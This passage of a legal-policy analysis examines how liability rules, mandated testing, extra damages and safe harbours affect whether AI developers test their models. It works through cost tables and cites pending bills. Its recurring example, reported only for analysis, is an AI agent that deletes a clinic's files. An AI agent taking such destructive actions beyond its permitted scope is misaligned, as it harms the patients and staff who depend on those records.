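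A calculation shows when he is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the flaw and allow a $2 million fix, which would reduce the harm to $10 million. Suppose also that the test report would let victims prove that the flaw caused the remaining harm.

If the developer runs the test, its expected cost under strict liability is $2.2 million: $1 million for the test, plus a 10% chance of paying $12 million for the fix and the remaining harm. Under negligence, its expected cost is $1.2 million, because a developer that tests the model and fixes the flaw has taken reasonable care and does not owe damages for the remaining harm. If the developer does not test, its expected cost depends on how easily victims could prove causation without the test report. The table assumes that juries always consider the failure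 to test careless.

| Chance of proving causation without the report | Expected cost of not testing | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million | Test | Test |
| 40% | $2 million | Don't test | Test |
| 10% | $0.5 million | Don't test | Don't test |

The middle row supports Ramakrishnan, since only negligence gives the developer enough reason to test. But strict liability can give the stronger reason when causation is obvious and carelessness is hard to prove. In the first row, if juries found a developer that hadn't tested negligent only 20% of the time, skipping the test would cost it an expected $1 million under negligence, so it would not test. Under strict liability it would still face the full $5 million and would run the test.

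This also helps explain an older disagreement between the economist Steven Shavell and Wagner. Shavell argued that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information about risk. Wagner objected that he had assumed victims could prove their case without the company's research. Shavell's conclusion fits the first row, and Wagner's objection applies to the other two.

The clinic's case is close to the first row because the log identifies the agent. A bill before a Rhode Island Senate committee in 2025, S0358, would have helped the patient's family. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the bill would make developers liable for injuries to people other than the user if the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human, even if the developer had taken considerable care. Such a rule might encourage this developer to test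 more.

The hospital case could be closer to the last row. If the criminal used a downloaded model, the family might be unable to prove which one. Ramakrishnan points out that the causation requirement can therefore reward a developer for publishing its model, the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, the developer must at least consider that a jury might find publishing it careless.

In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would remove some of the obstacles that third parties face when they sue a developer, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described it in October 2026 as draft legislation. Its effect on testing would depend on which part of the plaintiff's burden it eased. In the table, raising the chance of proving causation from 10% to 40% would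 lead a developer to test under negligence, but not under strict liability.

### Requiring tests

Ramakrishnan favours a legal duty to investigate and reduce the risks of the most advanced models, with officials or independent experts checking that developers do it properly. Rane would also have developers publish the results, or share sensitive data and code securely with trusted outsiders. Companies could then no longer avoid a damaging record by choosing not to investigate. The main drawback is that someone has to choose the tests and keep them current, and companies may run only the tests required. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without becoming safer.

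Several federal drafts would move in this direction. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states from regulating model development for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft from September includes a duty of care and would override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft sets the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The House and Anthropic drafts concentrate on disasters, so they would probably produce few records about an agent that deletes a clinic's files.

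Independent evaluators could keep their own copy of the evidence, which the company could not quietly discard. Ramakrishnan and Rane both support using independent evaluators, though the shortage of independent experts would limit this remedy too.

### Making ignorance more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer wrongfully injures someone and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or did not hire independent evaluators to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, the lack of evaluators could also make directors and officers personally liable. The absence of a testing record would then count against the company. But a plaintiff would collect the extra damages only after winning, so they would have to be large where causation is hard to prove. In the table's last row, total damages would have to exceed 2.4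 times the harm before a developer facing negligence liability would prefer to test. Damages that large could bankrupt a company for overlooking a danger that few others would have investigated.

Wagner proposed a different penalty for manufacturers that had not done minimal testing. A victim would only have to show exposure to the product and a serious illness that it could plausibly have caused, and the manufacturer would then have to disprove causation. The drawback is that companies might have to pay for harm they did not cause. In the hospital case, if three developers had published untested models capable of the attack, each would have to prove that the criminal had used another developer's model.

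Bernstein (2005) made a similar objection to a later proposal by Berger and Aaron Twerski, which would have let patients sue over undisclosed drug risks without proving that the drug had injured them. He warned of a wave of suits over safe and effective drugs. This objection applies less to Wagner's proposal, because a manufacturer could avoid the presumption by running a few inexpensive tests.

### Protecting companies that test

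A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed one for AI developers that comply with third-party standards. AI Frontiers also doubts that there are enough qualified auditors. Wagner would give a manufacturer immunity if it tested comprehensively, found little risk and published the tests in full. Rane would allow safe harbours only in extraordinary or low-risk cases.

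Companies would have good reason to create the records a safe harbour requires, but other records would matter less. Under Wagner's version, immunity would survive even if later studies found the product harmful. That rule is better suited to a chemical whose dangers nobody could have known about than to an AI agent that its developer can change at any time. If the clinic's developer earned immunity in April and then failed to act on complaints about deletions it received in June, the patient's family could not recover damages from it. A legislature could avoid this by ending the immunity once the developer learns of a serious problem.

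A limited privilege would instead keep some safety reports out of court. Companies have asked judges for one with little success, but Congress created one for health care in 2005. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act protects certain analyses that hospitals and doctors prepare for approved safety organisations, but not the patient's medical records. Under a similar law for AI, the family could still obtain the test results and logs, but not an engineer's analysis of why the agent deletes files. Engineers could write more frankly, but the family would lose some of its best evidence of notice. It might learn that the agent had deleted files in three tests, but not see the memo in which an engineer explained the danger to the head of product.
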